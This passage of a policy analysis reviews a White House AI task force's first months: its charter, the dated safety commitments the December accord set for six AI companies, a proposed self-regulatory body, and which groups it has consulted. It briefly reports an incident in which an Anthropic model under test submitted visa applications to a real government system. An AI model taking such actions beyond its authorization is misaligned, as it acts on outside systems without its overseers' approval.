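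Infrastructure operators are not among the director's usual customers. In written answers to senators (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton*), Clayton said the director's role is to provide accurate intelligence to the president, policymakers, senior military commanders and Congress. A town's water manager is more likely to have met someone from CISA or the FBI. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads investigations of significant cyber incidents, CISA's parent department leads assistance to victims, and the director's office supports both with intelligence. That office has also had less capacity for this work since August 2025, when it announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40% and fold its cyber threat intelligence center into other units.

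Publishing more is also in tension with the director's legal responsibility to protect intelligence sources. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so they can use it against foreign targets, even though every operator with that software would want to know about it.

Local groups that oppose data centers might also be reluctant to bring their complaints to Clayton, who agreed to have intelligence agencies monitor "agents of foreign propaganda". The committee's chairman asked for that commitment after describing reports that China and other adversaries were stirring up opposition to data center construction. Such campaigns may well exist, but many residents oppose data centers for their own reasons, such as noise or power bills.

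Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers called for clear federal accountability for AI risks to infrastructure in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (2026), published less than two weeks before the announcement. Clayton's appointment gives the public one person to hold responsible, but it adds a leader to a field that already includes CISA, the FBI, the Treasury and the national cyber director. On balance, Clayton is well placed to get warnings out of the intelligence agencies but poorly placed to get a small utility to act on them. The force would probably work best if he concentrated on declassification and left relations with operators to CISA and the sectors' lead agencies, provided they had enough staff.

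### Contact with operators since 4 October

A limited search of the public record up to 6 December 2026 found no documented meeting, call or correspondence between the force and an infrastructure operator acting in that capacity. Any such contact is especially likely to stay private, because operators would be discussing their own weaknesses.

There are firmer signs that the force intends to engage infrastructure providers than there are for consumers or religious groups. It has a committee on critical infrastructure, and Scott Kupor's early list of industries to consult included energy and financial services. Some of the companies that met with the force about the September accord also run data centers or communications networks, but they attended as AI developers.

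Agencies continued their ordinary work with operators throughout this period. CISA helped organizations that hackers had attacked, and the FBI published its December warning. Cairncross spoke to the telecommunications industry before the force existed. On 17 November the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit, held a cybersecurity summit with sessions on energy, industrial systems and AI for infrastructure defenders, listed in Aspen Digital's *2026 Aspen Cyber Summit* (2026). The agencies' work could count as engagement on the literal reading of Trump's post if the force coordinated any of it, but none of the accounts of this work mention the force.

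## What the force has done since October

By 6 December 2026 the Super Intelligence Force had used 52 of its 120 days. Nearly all its known work in that time concerns AI companies, which already had better access to the White House than any other group on Trump's list.

The evidence comes from news reports and White House statements, and there are few of either between 17 October and 2 December. It does not include the Federal Register, hearing transcripts or budget documents, which might show whether the force has its own staff, money or public contact point, and whether its members have testified about it.

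### October: a warning, then a charter

The force took its first "action" before it had formally met, in response to an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications while the company was testing it. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this account of the incident to a State Department spokesman. The State Department's involvement suggests that the applications reached a real government system.

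The same week, the force's four leaders publicly warned every AI company about late reports and weak fixes, although the incident involved only one company. This appears to be the action Gold describes.

The force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October, where it adopted its charter and commissioned the risk report from the president's science advisers. It announced these decisions itself, first to Semafor. Gold reported that in the announcement the force promised to engage with frontier model developers "throughout its work".

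Clayton called the meeting "very good" on CNBC the next morning and said it built on the September accord, according to Stan. The division of work fits that description, since Clayton took on the accord's working group and Emil Michael took on the system AI companies are to use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

Michael's system could be the most useful thing the force builds, because officials can't respond to an incident they don't know about. But it relies on companies to report their own failures. Someone harmed by a chatbot can complain to the FTC, and a hospital that suspects an AI-assisted attack can call the FBI. Unless those agencies share their reports, the force will mostly learn about AI from the companies that make it.

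### November: Trump on guardrails and regulation

In September Trump refused to support calls for "guardrails". By early November he had softened, telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

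These remarks are compatible if Trump accepts safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily but rejects strict government rules. The September accord takes the same approach. Neither remark, as quoted, mentions the force or any request from a named group.

The second remark still matters to some of those groups. Pope Leo's encyclical also used the idea of "robust regulation", as Crux described it, when it called for such rules in May. The phrase is common, so Trump probably wasn't answering the pope, and he was addressing foreign leaders, so he may have been thinking mainly of international rules. But if he meant domestic policy too, the bishops and consumer groups who want binding laws would be asking the force to recommend something he has already ruled out. They might do better to ask for narrower measures, such as protections for children, which Trump could accept as guardrails.

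### December: deadlines for the accord

On Thursday 3 December the force met the six companies that had signed the accord. The news first came from an unnamed administration official cited by Semafor. The White House confirmed it that evening by publishing the commitments on X. In its report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), Semafor describes the companies' representatives as "AI company leaders".

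The accord had set out four layers of oversight without dates. Stan lists what each company has now agreed to do.

By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

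This is a real improvement on a document that had no timetable. The dates also suit the force, because the last falls 12 days before its own report is due. Clayton could tell Trump which companies had kept their commitments, and a missed deadline would be a good argument for replacing the voluntary accord with a law.

The commitments are still weak in places. They remain voluntary, and no date applies to the auditors' work, so a company could meet its deadline just by signing a contract. The board meeting is only an aim. The order is also a little odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be judging rules it helped write.

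Outsiders should be able to check the roadmaps, which the companies have promised to announce, but will find it harder to judge the internal standards unless the companies or the force publish them.

The companies that attended were also a small part of the AI industry, which includes thousands of businesses if "super intelligence" is used as broadly as Trump uses it. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models but did not sign the accord, and the White House did not list them among the attendees, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Small developers had no obvious way to raise concerns that the largest companies would write standards only they could afford to meet.

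### A possible self-regulatory body

Clayton may give companies a larger role by letting industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The December commitments do not include one, so this may have been only an early idea.

A self-regulatory organization lets an industry write rules for its own members and punish those who break them. As chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton oversaw one such organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which examines and fines stockbrokers. FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the commission can reject its rules. An AI body without a similar law would struggle to discipline companies because they could leave.

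The electricity industry had a similar experience. Utilities formed a reliability council in 1968, after a blackout in the Northeast, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and Congress responded in 2005 with a law that led to mandatory standards. The voluntary period was useful because engineers worked out many of the technical rules before Congress acted.

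Such a body could also give the other named groups a vote on the standards. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, and if Clayton insisted on something similar for AI, the board could include a consumer advocate or a grid engineer. Otherwise, the companies alone would set the standards.

### How the companies' access compares

The table compares known contact with the force since 4 October for the companies and the other named groups. "None found" means that limited searches found no contact, though private contact may have taken place.

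| Group | Meetings with the force | Most senior officials present | Documents produced | Decisions influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | At least one, on 3 December | All four of the force's leaders | Five dated commitments | The accord's deadlines |
| Consumers and public interest groups | None found | None known | None found | None known |
| Religious organizations | None found | None known | None found | None known |
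| Critical infrastructure providers | None found | None known | None found | None known |

Clayton, Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson attended the December meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also attended. He co-chairs the council that is writing the force's risk report. Stan does not list Vice President JD Vance or Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as present, although Carter had named both as members of the force.

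The seniority of the officials a group meets can be misleading, though. The Catholic bishops who visited the White House in October stood behind Trump, but there are no reports that they discussed AI. The companies' meeting mattered more because it ended in a decision, although how much they influenced that decision is uncertain. Nobody has reported which dates the force first proposed, so the companies may have negotiated dates that suited them or accepted ones they disliked.

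There are innocent explanations for the gap. The force needs AI companies to take steps such as reporting incidents and hiring auditors, while it mostly needs information or goodwill from the others. Six companies are also easier to meet with than consumers as a whole. The first contact was a reprimand, and a company under FTC investigation may not have considered a meeting with Ferguson a privilege.

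Press coverage probably exaggerates the difference as well, because reporters are more likely to cover a meeting with Google and OpenAI than a phone call to a consumer group. This matters less for religious organizations, because the White House was quick to publicize the bishops' prayer and would have had good reason to do the same if the force had met prominent pastors about AI.

None of this would matter much if the force heard from the other groups before settling its recommendations. On 6 December, it had 68 days left. But the longer it waits, the more any consultation will resemble the one Dick Cheney's energy task force held with environmental groups after a first draft was largely complete.

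### Competing readings of the mandate

Trump's wording is the best evidence that the force is meant to broaden who is heard on AI. Only AI executives had signed the accord five days earlier, and he could easily have left the other groups out of his post. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, broadly favored the force and called its justification "clear" because the United States should lead in identifying AI's threats and risks. His advice to work with major stakeholders supports a broad mandate, though he gave it before the force first met.

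The force's conduct so far gives this reading little support. A good test would be whether the force meets people who disagree with it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Team Human has a strong claim to be a public interest group. Clayton rejected a pause before he took charge of the force, so he would learn more from meeting Team Human than from meeting a group that already agreed with him.

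Another reading is that the list was a political answer to public unease. Kupor came close to saying so when he spoke of showing Americans that AI "is good", and the post appeared a month before an election. If so, naming churches and consumers may have been all the administration needed to do. That would explain two months with no known outreach, but so would the view that the list never meant much in the first place. Outreach in December or January, after the election, would count against a purely electoral motive.

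The day after the announcement, IBTimes UK complained in the full headline of *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) that Trump had not said what the force "will actually do". That was fair then, but it is much less fair now. In two months the force has acquired a charter, three committees, a deadline and dated promises from six of the world's most important AI companies, and a body without legal powers could easily have achieved less.

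Yet the skeptics may still be right about the outreach. Almost all of the force's visible work follows from the accord, which supports Daws' description of the force as a way to put the accord into operation. That description fits the force's conduct better than the other three accounts do. It explains why the companies came first and why the work has moved fastest where the accord left gaps. It doesn't explain why Trump named four other groups or why the force set up a committee on critical infrastructure. That committee is the best reason to think the mandate will eventually reach beyond the AI industry.

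### Groups missing from the list

Several groups with a large stake in AI are not on the list of five that Fortune and other outlets reported. Trump did not forbid the force to talk to other groups, so it can still meet with them, but they have no claim to be heard. Some of them might qualify as "public interest groups", depending on how officials use the term.

Workers are the most striking omission, since fear for jobs is among the most common worries about AI. Unions don't fit the standard definition of a public interest group well, because they exist to win better pay and conditions for their members. They come closer when they campaign for a law that would protect every worker, such as a limit on automated firing. And only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Consumer groups could raise some of the same concerns. The National Consumers League, for example, began in 1899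 by campaigning against sweatshops and still works on labor issues.

Writers, musicians and other creators have a similar problem. They usually ask mainly for payment for the work that companies use to train models, or for control over it. A guild that asks for this mostly seeks to benefit its own profession. A library association that wants broad public access to knowledge would more easily count as a public interest group, and it might well oppose the guild.

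Independent scientists have better access to the force. A research nonprofit can qualify as a public interest group, and academics can reach the force through the president's science advisers. But the president chooses those advisers, and the topics they are to cover for the force do not include jobs or copyright, so a scientist who studies either would need another route.

States and Congress are different because, as governments, they would not ordinarily be called public interest groups. The White House has other offices for dealing with both. Congressional leaders had little need for a place on the list, since House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September lunch. The states' absence is more significant because they have passed many of the AI laws that now bind companies. A governor or attorney general could tell the force which of those laws had worked, but the administration has set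 out to challenge such laws in court.

Workers would be among the easiest of the missing groups for the force to hear from. Kupor's agency sets personnel policy for about two million federal employees, many of whom already use AI at work. He could ask them about it without adding anyone to Trump's list.
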